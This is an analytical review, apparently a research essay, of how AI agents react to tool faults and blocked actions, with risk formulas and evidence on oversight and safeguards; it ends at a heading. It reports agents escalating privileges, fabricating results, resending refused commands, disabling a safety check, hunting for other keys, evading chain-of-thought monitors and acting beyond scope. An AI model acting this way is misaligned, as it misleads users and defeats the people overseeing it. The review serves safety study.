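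Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in about 10%: immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one safer tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. As a share of the scenarios still left at each stage, that is 0.9% at the start, 2.4% after one safer tool and at least 6.7% after two. The earlier formula for repeated error messages assumed the same chance of a harmful response each time. If the chance rises with each blocked attempt, as it did here, a lasting fault is more dangerous than that formula suggests.

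These agents had permission to use all six tools, so escalating was unnecessarily risky but not unauthorised. Every scenario had the same number of tools, so the experiment can't show whether adding more powerful ones makes escalation more likely.

Labelling tools by privilege level helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reruns the same scenarios on eight models, with each tool's privilege level shown in its description. The labels cut the use of unnecessarily powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed escalation until the agent had tried the safer tools, so they would help most with faults that clear quickly.

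### Spare tools as a safe way out

Removing tools can also be dangerous. In one disaster relief scenario, *AgentAbstain* (2026) removes the tool for checking whether supplies are available and leaves only the tool for requesting them. The instructions require the agent to check first. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the missing tool and offered the user three options, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also declined to go ahead. But in another run, the agent made no tool calls and invented the entire result.

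A fallback is useful only if the agent notices that it needs one. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with a planted fault and another route to the right answer. The agents gave the right answer in 46% of runs, failed honestly in 37%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17%. The last figure rose to 38% when the faulty tool returned only part of its data. In one example, an agent that had received only half of the rows reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An agent may mislead the user in this way without intending to.

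In Kaynar and colleagues' study, agents failed honestly in 78% of runs where a file was locked. In the Cornell experiment, 80% of runs with a denied permission on a local file contained a harmful response. The models and scoring differed, and Kaynar and colleagues graded only the final answer, so they could have missed harmful steps along the way. They also limited which commands agents could run and stopped them from changing file permissions. When they let agents change permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success on the locked-file tasks rose from 10% to 82%. They count this as recovery, but if somebody had locked the file on purpose, unlocking it would be a harmful response. Giving an agent more ways to act can therefore make it more dangerous even as its score improves.

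### Scores with more tools and more turns

Two benchmarks compare tasks that involve different numbers of tools. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks, each with a planted but recoverable problem such as a timeout or a renamed data field. Every model did worse on tasks with five or more tools than on tasks with three or fewer. The drop was 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 15 for GLM-5.1. These counts refer to the tools specified for each task, which may differ from the tools an agent used, since the most accurate model averaged only 0.77 calls per specified tool.

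*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares scores by the number of available tools and the number of turns, where a new turn begins whenever a call needs the result of an earlier one. Across 580 office and customer service scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.2 with one tool available to 62.3 with seven, and from 82.3 for one turn to 51.2 for seven. A run counted as correct only if both the answer and the sequence of tool calls were right, so an agent could lose marks without harming anyone.

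ComplexMCP and Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* have cleaner comparisons because they change one condition while keeping the tasks the same.

| Study | What varied | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Tools specified for the task | Average success of 42% with up to three tools, 39% with four, 34% with five or more | Each group contains different tasks |
| Naik and colleagues | Tools available, or turns required | Score down 15.9 points from one to seven tools, and 31.1 from one to seven turns | Scenarios with more tools or turns may be harder anyway |
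| Gupta | Fault rate per call, either zero or about 17.5% | Success down 7.5 or 10 points, depending on the agent's design | Only 20 tasks and two older models |
| Li and colleagues | Irrelevant tools available | Clear decline in two of four models | Only 47 tasks |

The main problem with the first two studies is that they don't separate the effect of faults from the difficulty of the tasks. Tian and colleagues reran 200 tasks without faults, and success was 35 to 50 points higher, so the faults clearly mattered. But that comparison combines tasks with few and many tools. If tasks with five tools are harder even when everything works, faults don't cause all of the decline.

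The tool and turn results in *Guardian Agent Bench* also overlap, because a scenario that takes seven turns probably needs several tools. Part of the apparent effect of tool count may therefore come from the number of turns, or the reverse. The steeper decline with turns suggests that the agent finds chains of dependent calls harder than choosing from a longer list of tools, but it doesn't separate the two effects.

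### Whether the effects add or multiply

The shared formula predicts that the effects of length and fault rate multiply. If a run has twice as many calls and each is twice as likely to meet a fault, the expected number of harmful responses should be four times as high. If the two effects added instead, it would be three times as high. No study in the table measured harmful responses under both conditions, so the prediction remains untested for harm.

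The results for task success can't settle the question either. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 would score 85 on scenarios with one tool and one turn. Subtracting both losses that Naik and colleagues found would give 38 for scenarios with seven tools and seven turns, while applying the two declines as proportions would give 42. Telling these predictions apart would take about 1,100 runs of that combination, even if the researchers knew the other scores exactly.

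Gupta combined two kinds of stress, faults and reworded instructions. Success fell from 97% with neither to 84% with both. If the separate losses added, success would have been about 78% to 81%, and if they multiplied, about one point higher. The combined result came from at most 80 runs, so its margin of error is at least 8 points and it is compatible with either prediction.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) offers a better comparison of length because it tests the same pieces of work separately and in chains. If the pieces failed independently, agents should have completed 41% of 20-part chains, but they completed 74%. This is evidence against predicting failure on a long task by compounding the failure rates of its separate pieces. However, at least part of the gap exists because the grading of chains skips some intermediate checks that the separate tasks include. Those checks could also matter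 for harm.

None of these studies varies run length, tool count and fault rate independently. Even *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which tests several agent designs with and without faults, switches off irrelevant tool servers. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that relatively few benchmarks treat even length as a controlled variable. An experiment could give agents versions of one job with 50 or 500 calls, 5 or 50 installed tools, and a low or high fault rate, then count harmful responses in each of the eight combinations. Researchers would also need to keep the mix of faults the same, because a locked file and a half-empty response lead to very different behaviour.

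### Faults that disable many tools at once

Adding up the fault rates of an agent's tools overcounts the separate faults when one fault affects several tools. An expired credential can block the agent's file store, calendar and ticket system at once, and a network outage can block everything. Engineers call these common-cause failures and often describe them with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share *β* of each component's failures comes from events that disable all the components, while the rest affect one component at a time.

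If an agent has *n* tools and each has *g* faults per hour, the number of separate faults per hour is

$$n(1-\beta)g+\beta g$$

instead of *ng*. For example, take ten tools that each fail once every 100 hours on average, and let *β* be 0.3. Over 1,000 hours, independent tools would produce 100 separate faults. With common causes, there would be 70 faults that affect one tool and 3 that affect all ten, or 73 in total. Each tool still fails ten times, but the failures come from fewer events.

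Those three events are harder to work around because they also disable the fallbacks. Suppose the agent responds harmfully to 2% of faults when another tool still works, and to 65% when none does. (The second figure is close to the Cornell result, where the planted faults never cleared.) Independent faults would lead to about 2 harmful responses in 1,000 hours. With common causes, the 70 single faults would lead to 1.4 and the three shared ones to about 2, for a total of 3.4. That is about 70% more harmful responses, even though there are 27% fewer faults.

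In this model with *n* tools, faults that share a cause increase harm only if the agent is more than *n* times as likely to respond harmfully without a fallback as with one. For example, if an agent with ten tools has a 2% chance of responding harmfully when it has a fallback, its chance without one must exceed 20%. An agent that reliably stops when nothing works could therefore do less harm when its faults share a cause.

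When a shared credential fails, the tools that still work are often those that use a different credential. The agent may then be able to continue only by using a key issued for another purpose, like the token at PocketOS. A fallback with its own narrow permissions would be safer, since it would keep working without giving the agent extra power.

A second agent is a poor fallback if it runs on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a test in which two such agents failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Using models from different companies reduced the overlap but did not remove it.

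People can easily underestimate how much a common cause of failure limits the value of backups. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) analyses groups of agents that vote on an answer, using a formula much like the beta-factor model. It concludes that 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could reach a target of 3.4 errors per million even if their errors had a correlation of 0.99. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's own formula gives an error rate of about 5% at that correlation, hardly better than one agent. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives about 500 errors per million.

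The share *β* for real agents' tools is largely unknown, because experimenters usually plant a fault in one tool at a time. A company could estimate *β* from its logs by checking how often several tools failed within the same few minutes, but it would need to group those failures by cause.

### What makes an environment complex

The number of tools is a crude measure of complexity, since the danger at PocketOS came from what a single request could reach. Four measurable features describe this kind of complexity better.

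| Feature | How to measure it | How it could raise risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Number of steps or systems that rely on another's output | One fault or mistake affects later work |
| Rate of change | Changes per hour made by anyone other than the agent | What the agent knows goes out of date |
| Shared state | Share of the data the agent can alter that other people or programs also use | A local fix damages somebody else's work |
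| Hidden permissions | Number of powers or restrictions that the agent can't see before it acts | The agent misjudges what an action will do |

Most of the evidence on dependencies concerns task success. Success declined with more turns in *Guardian Agent Bench*, and models in *Beyond Function Calling* averaged 42% on tasks whose calls could run in parallel and 37% on those whose calls had to run in sequence. These averages come from different tasks, so the gap may not be due to sequencing alone. *GRADE* (2026) tests whether dependencies found in the records of agents' runs help predict failure, but larger runs also contain more dependencies, and adjusting for run length does not fully correct for this.

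Experimenters have also varied how much the environment changes during a task. In *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark of geographic tasks, success fell further as the number of changes rose. Agents did not substantially shift their checks towards the end of the task to catch late changes. According to *EnvOS* (2026), acting on out-of-date information is a dominant way to fail in another benchmark. The paper also cites an experiment on 100 changing browser tasks, in which more information between steps raised success by 17 to 48 points.

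Researchers can easily produce harmful results by designing misleading information for agents. In *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) found that agents took the wrong course in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83%) after seeing false or outdated claims that they could have checked. But the researchers assumed that an attacker might control those claims, and used the results of earlier runs to design later cases. The failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents mishandle ordinary stale data.

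Researchers have done less direct testing of hidden permissions. Yang and colleagues varied what tools were allowed to do, and the follow-up study found that making those permissions visible reduced escalation. Some ComplexMCP tasks test whether an agent can discover that it has to request extra privileges. Because the request is part of the correct solution, the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent knows when not to request or use a permission.

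ComplexMCP offers better evidence on shared state, because it counts unintended changes as well as completed tasks. Its applications keep their data from one call to the next, and an agent may start with somebody's unfinished work. In one case, a shopping cart already contained a banana, and the agent added its own items without checking the cart, then paid for everything. This happened without an environmental fault, but a similar assumption after a fault could do as much harm. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests related problems in business software, where one edit can trigger hidden changes elsewhere, but only 50 of its 234 tasks require the agent to carry out work.

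Task success is also a poor measure of harm in the ComplexMCP results. The benchmark expresses unintended changes as a percentage of the changes a task required. GLM-4.7 and Claude Opus 4 both completed about 42% of tasks, but their rates of unintended change were 10.9% and 7.4%. GPT-5.1 completed only 19% and had a rate of 1.4%, partly because it often gave up. Human volunteers completed 94% with a rate of 0.8%.

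When Claude Opus 4 was given only the 30 tools that best matched each request, its rate of unintended change fell from 7.4% to 2.3%, but its success rate also fell, from 42% to 11%. The selection left out tools that the work depended on, such as those for intermediate steps the request didn't mention. It would be more useful to remove the tools that can do the most damage and keep those the agent needs to check its work, but the experiment chose tools only by their relevance to the request.

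## Whether capability and human oversight offset longer exposure

An agent meets more faults on a longer run, but it need not do more harm if another term in the shared formula improves enough to compensate. The expected number of uncaught harmful responses is about *N f q* (1 − *c*). If the number of calls, *N*, rises tenfold, expected harm stays level only if the response probability, *q*, or the uncaught share, 1 − *c*, falls to a tenth. Developers hope that better models will lower *q* and that people will keep *c* high. The evidence that better models lower *q* is fairly good, though most of it comes from the companies that sell them. The evidence that people keep *c* high is poor, at least when they have to approve actions one by one.

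### Model size and tool faults

Experimenters usually choose their own mix of faults, but *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* bases its mix on developers' complaints. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and had GPT-4o sort them by what went wrong and how long it lasted. About 14,800 threads described a failure. In the resulting mix, 91% of faults were permanent, 71% produced an explicit error message, and 19% returned wrong or malformed data. Developers seldom report a connection that dropped once, so the mix is harsher than everyday use, and the researchers treat it as a stress test.

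Two of OpenAI's open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, attempted 25 tasks in three harnesses. Across the 1,350 runs, the faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no more of its fault-free score than the smaller one, although the margin of error leaves room for a modest difference. Under faults, the larger model also finished fewer of its runs, 91.1% compared with 95.6% for the smaller one. Half of that gap was already present without faults, and the rest could be chance.

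Faults affected an average of 4.6 calls per run for the larger model, compared with 3.9 for the smaller one. Some of these calls hit the same fault, since a permanent fault affects every later call of the same kind. The larger model also retried broken tools slightly longer when it got stuck (4.5 attempts in a row against 3.9). If every error message carried the same small chance of a harmful response, 18% more messages would mean about 18% more risk. To keep the risk equal, the larger model would have to be 15% less likely to respond harmfully to each message. Whether it was is unknown, because the experiment scored the quality of the work and not harm. Both models are also weak by the standards of late 2026.

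The harness made a bigger difference to exposure. Runs averaged 8.6 affected calls with one harness, which made a new plan after each failure and usually switched to another tool. They averaged about 2 with the other two harnesses, which more often stopped using tools and wrote an answer.

### Fifteen models and twelve measures

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite about faults. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general research questions and 26 simulated airline service tasks. Their twelve measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to disturbances, the ability to predict failure, and safety. One measure divides a model's success rate with planted faults by its success rate without them, and most models scored close to the maximum of 1.

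The difference comes largely from how the faults worked. Rabanser and colleagues planted a fault in 20% of calls, but the software that planted it also retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. An agent saw an error only when all three retries failed, and the chance of that is

$$0.7\times 0.5\times 0.3 = 0.105$$

Only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent, and retrying the call would nearly always work. The high scores show that brief faults are close to a solved problem when a harness retries failed calls, but they are little evidence of how agents respond to permanent faults, such as a password that will never work.

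The safety results are more encouraging, because the most recent models broke rules much less often than older ones in the airline tasks, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Most of these cases, which a language model judged, were unrelated to a fault.

Models' ability to judge their own performance improved less. Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on the research questions they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that can't tell when it is failing has less reason to stop and report it. Consistency was also low. The researchers gave an agent 1 if it always succeeded or always failed at a task and 0 if it succeeded half the time, so an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Scores for an earlier set of 14 models ranged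 from 0.30 to 0.75, according to a summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan in *New Paper*. A company that sees an agent do a job well once has therefore learned rather little about how the next run will go.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that unsupervised high-stakes work needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach those rates. They say they could be wrong, and AI has improved quickly since they wrote.

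### Newer models at a blocked action

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that a more capable agent can have a lower *q*. In one test, each run began just after the agent had hit a barrier in a simulated workplace, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are close to rates per fault because every run started at a barrier. The test covered one kind of fault, in mostly low-stakes situations, with OpenAI's other safeguards switched off.

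OpenAI built that test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on it. The same is true of another test, in which an automatic reviewer had just refused a command. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by resending nearly the same command, and Astra never did. When a task needed a web search and the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention the fault ten times as often as Astra.

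A broader test put the models in office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though each task had a safe way to finish.

| Share of runs with an unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Any kind, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

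(The rates for single kinds of harm can be higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI counted them only in tasks where they could occur.)

If *q* fell as much as the workarounds did, from 64% to 19%, runs could become 3.4 times as long before expected harm returned to its old level. By the same calculation, the office test results would allow runs 5.5 times as long, or 2.7 times with the approval instructions. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour there, which would allow runs about twice as long. The simulation is probably the best guide to ordinary coding, because OpenAI designed the other tests to provoke mistakes. In the simulation, Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

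These figures may make Astra look safer than it is. OpenAI warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and that a clean result in one setting doesn't guarantee one in another. A measured rate of 0.0% also doesn't rule out a real risk. If a test had 500 runs, a true rate of 0.6% would still produce no cases about one time in twenty. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical reading of the card, finds no convincing evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol and does not rule out that Astra is faking good behaviour. It adds that Astra could pass many of the published tests without faking.

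New models also do not always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly equal to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than that of the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. For the next version, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, although that rating covers much more than reactions to faults.

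### More skill in diagnosis and in workarounds

There is a good argument that more capable agents should handle faults better. Many harmful responses start with a wrong diagnosis, such as the agent's belief at PocketOS that a volume held only staging data. An agent that understands the system can recognize that an error is temporary, or find a permitted way to do the task before it considers a forbidden one. It also needs fewer calls to do the same job, which lowers its exposure to faults.

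The opposite argument is that more skilled agents can also respond harmfully in more ways. In the Cornell experiment, several kinds of overreach became more common as OpenAI's models improved, and agents did not mention about half of their harmful behaviours in their final answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on the hardest research questions than on easy ones, a pattern they call "try harder". People also give better agents harder work, so the reduction in calls may not last.

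I find neither argument decisive on its own, because a developer can train an agent to be both persistent and respectful of barriers. Astra, for example, is more capable than Sol and works around barriers less.

However, capability can also affect the catch probability. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, the working notes that monitoring software reads. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A fall in a monitor's catch probability from 90% to 66% would cancel out a 3.4-fold reduction in *q* from better behaviour, though nobody has shown a drop that large in normal use.

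### How closely people supervise agents

People were giving agents more freedom even before these models appeared. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code records to measure how long the agent works after a user's prompt before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened slightly as new users arrived.

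New users let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

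That reading is plausible, but it relies on interruptions per stretch, and stretches vary in how many actions they contain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt set off about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 12 for users who seemed expert in the task and about 5 for novices. If long-standing users resemble the experts and newcomers the novices, long-standing users interrupt about 0.75 times per 100 actions and newcomers about once, so supervision per action would fall slightly with experience. The two studies define experience differently, so this is only a rough check.

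Expertise seems to help once something has gone wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 15% of those led by experts ended in a success that the record could confirm, compared with 4% of those led by novices. These figures measure finished work, so they don't show whether experts prevent more damage.

Within Anthropic, people intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less may be a sensible response to a better agent. But safety depends on whether people stopped making useful interventions, and the averages don't show that.

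Across Anthropic's wider business, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, where faults are probably hardest to diagnose. The share of calls with nobody involved therefore rose from 13% to 33%. Anthropic considers its estimates of human involvement upper limits.

It also judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible, in a sample of nearly a million calls, but a long run is more likely to include one than a single call is. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 10 calls would have an 8% chance of including at least one, and a run of 100 calls a 55% chance. Most would be proper, such as an email the user wanted to send, so the figure measures how often an agent could do lasting damage rather than how often it does. A language model judged each call separately, so it could miss a series of reversible steps that together have a permanent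 effect.

### The time between checks

Periodic checks work only if someone looks before the harm becomes irreversible. Engineers face a similar problem when they inspect safety devices that can fail without anyone noticing.

Suppose somebody checks an agent's work every *τ* minutes. A fault strikes at a random moment between two checks and sets off a harmful response, which becomes irreversible after a further delay. Let the delay follow an exponential distribution with an average of *m* minutes, so that the harm is equally likely to become final in any minute, given that it hasn't yet. If *u* minutes remain until the next check, the chance that the harm is final by then is 1 − *e*^(−*u*/*m*). Since the fault can strike at any moment, *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *τ*. Averaging over those values gives

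$$P(\text{too late})=\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau}\left(1-e^{-u/m}\right)du = 1-\frac{m}{\tau}\left(1-e^{-\tau/m}\right)$$

With an average delay of 30 minutes and hourly checks, *m*/*τ* is 0.5 and *e*^(−2) is 0.135, so the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.865, or 57%. The catch probability is the remaining 43% if the reviewer notices every problem.

A reviewer who notices only a share *d* of problems gets another chance at the next check, but only if the harm is still reversible. Adding up those chances gives

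$$c=\frac{d\,\frac{m}{\tau}\left(1-e^{-\tau/m}\right)}{1-(1-d)\,e^{-\tau/m}}$$

| Time between checks | Too late, if every check works | Too late, if each check notices half of problems | Too late, if harm always takes exactly 30 minutes and every check works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15% | 34% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 77% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 88% | 94% | 88% |

When checks are frequent, the chance of being too late is roughly *τ*/(2*m*), so halving the interval *τ* nearly halves the risk. Halving a long interval helps much less. Checking every two hours instead of every four lowers the chance only from 88% to 75%.

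The last column shows that the exponential assumption matters most for frequent checks. Under that assumption, some harm becomes irreversible within a minute or two, so even checks every ten minutes miss it. A company that can guarantee a fixed delay gives people more time to intervene. For example, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives anyone who checks once a day at least one chance to cancel.

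If a Claude Code user checks the work at the end of every stretch, the formula gives a 1% chance that the check comes too late for a typical 45-second stretch and a 48% chance for an extreme 45-minute one. But the 30-minute average delay is only an illustration, and real delays vary enormously. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. If the average delay were that short, checks every ten minutes would be too late more than 98% of the time. To protect against harm that fast, a safeguard has to act before the request goes through or make the request reversible.

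Frequent checks also tire people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer who looks every ten minutes soon notices only 10% of problems at each check, while one who looks once an hour notices 90%. The ten-minute reviewer would miss the problem or catch it too late 76% of the time, compared with 61% for the hourly reviewer, despite checking six times as often.

### Approval fatigue and automatic reviewers

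Asking for permission before each action avoids the delay altogether, because nothing happens until a person agrees, but people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to pay attention to plans and click through repeated requests to run commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

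A high approval rate could just mean that most requests are harmless. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

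This is the most direct measurement of a catch probability so far, and it gives the rising-risk view some support, because *c* can fall as a supervisor gets tired even if the agent behaves the same way all day. The effect on risk is small here because *c* started low. A drop from 17% to 5% raises the uncaught share from 83% to 95%, an increase of about a seventh. A reviewer whose catch rate fell from 95% to 80% would let through four times as much as at the start. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and people may be more careful with their own company's database.

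Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier, a second model that reviews actions and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. With the earlier illustrative values of *f* and *q*, an agent making 500 calls would produce 0.5 harmful responses on average. At these catch probabilities, 0.43 would get past the human reviewers and 0.055 past the classifier. A run would have to be nearly eight times as long for the classifier to let through as many harmful responses as the human reviewers would in 500 calls.

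Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have added almost no protection. Of those 116 commands, the testers had refused 6, although their overall refusal rate would suggest about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the combined protection.

Real overreach is harder to catch than a planted command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't give an agent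 permission to overwrite the project's history.

Several of the incidents behind this work began with an environmental fault. One agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other keys. When a safety check failed during a software deployment, another agent tried again with the check turned off. In a later case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to post it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked the post and asked the user what to do.

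Blocking an action creates a new obstacle, which the agent may try to get around. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to find a safer path, and returns control to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This limits *K*, the number of chances for the agent to do harm that arise from one fault.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because auto mode makes its product easier to use. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant clicking but points out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through. Willison would like outside confirmation, mainly of the claims about attacks, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

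### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also consult a person before it does anything risky. In Anthropic's study, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 12% of its stops were to request missing credentials or access, as the agent at PocketOS should have done, and another 11% were to get approval for an action.

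These are shares of the times Claude stopped, so they exclude the times it lacked a credential and found one itself. Calculating *q* would require counts of both. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Instructions can make agents ask for approval more often. In OpenAI's office test, a policy on when to get approval cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's fell less, from 6.8% to 4.3%, perhaps because it already asked in the obvious cases. Asking also pauses the agent's exposure to faults until somebody replies. But an agent left to work overnight may spend most of the night waiting, and its owner may then tell it to stop asking.

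### Backups, permissions and the cost of an incident

Some safeguards accept that harmful responses will get through and try to make them cheaper. If *D* is the average damage done by each one, the expected damage in a run is about

$$N f q\,(1-c)\,D$$

| Safeguard | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training or instructions to stop and ask | Lowers *q* | The agent doesn't recognise the action as risky |
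| Limit on retries and blocked attempts | Lowers *q* for lasting faults | The harm takes only one attempt |
| Approval by a person or a classifier | Raises *c* | Reviewers tire, or misjudge what the user allowed |
| Periodic review | Raises *c* for slow harm | The harm is final before the next check |
| Delay before deletion | Raises *c* by giving people more time | Nobody looks during the delay |
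| Backups | Lower *D* | The same request deletes them, or they are out of date |
| Narrow permissions | Lower *D* and remove some harmful options | More requests fail, so *f* rises |

*D* should be an average over bad cases as well as ordinary ones, as backups illustrate. If a company backs up its data every day and a deletion comes at a random moment, it loses 12 hours of work on average. If there is also a 5% chance that the latest backup is gone and the company has to use a three-month-old copy, as PocketOS at first did, the average loss rises to about 120 hours, nine tenths of which comes from that 5%. Checking that the agent's credentials can't reach the backups may therefore reduce the average loss more than backing up twice as often. Backups also can't take back a leaked password or a sent email.

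Narrow permissions are probably the most valuable safeguard against PocketOS's kind of accident, since a token that could only manage web domains could not have deleted a volume. But every restriction makes the system refuse more requests, and agents handled denied permissions badly in the Cornell experiment. If tighter permissions raised the fault rate from 0.02 to 0.03 and changed nothing else except *D*, the company's expected loss would fall only if *D* fell by more than a third. *D* may fall by far more, because it depends on the most valuable thing the agent can reach. Companies can keep the fault rate down by giving the agent all the permissions the task needs at the start and a simple way to request more.

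## How well incident rates can be measured

A company has to get the numbers for these formulas from records of agents at work. Several such records appeared in 2026, and their rates range from about eight events per ten runs to less than one per 20,000. Most of that spread comes from differences in what people counted and how they looked for it, so the rates are poor evidence of which agents are safer.

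### Four records from 2026

Researchers used a language model to search 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of misbehaviour. In 1.8% of the sessions that came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection contributed by open-source developers, the agent severely oversold its work, making it sound more complete or better tested than it was. In 1.9%, the agent severely weakened a review or another check on its work without permission. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or the agent's conduct was flagrant, so some severe cases did little damage. In one, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. This was a harmful response to an environmental fault, but the user soon noticed.

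*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted only problems that developers objected to. It found 16,118 such episodes in 20,574 sessions, which included most of the *SWE-chat* sessions. About 90% of the episodes only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust, and 8% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 did damage that was hard to reverse, or about one per 1,900 sessions.

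OpenAI's figures cover far more work. In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' trajectories over five months, according to the trade news site IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert, and none set off the highest-level alert, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Tens of millions means at least 20 million, so there was at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the rate in ordinary work was lower.

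The fourth record is the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 runs (8.2%), agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, which formed a few connected lines of activity. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

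| Record | What counted as an event | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
| The 8,600 coding sessions | Severe overselling or weakening of checks | A language model read each session, and a second model challenged the severe cases |
| Tang and colleagues | Any problem the developer objected to | A language model looked for objections and filtered out unsupported cases |
| OpenAI | A moderate or high-severity alert | An automatic monitor, with staff reviewing escalated cases |
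| AISI | An action outside the scope of the test | A network alarm, followed by a review of every run |

None of these records gives the number of environmental faults that agents met, so none can provide a response probability.

### Why the rates can't be pooled

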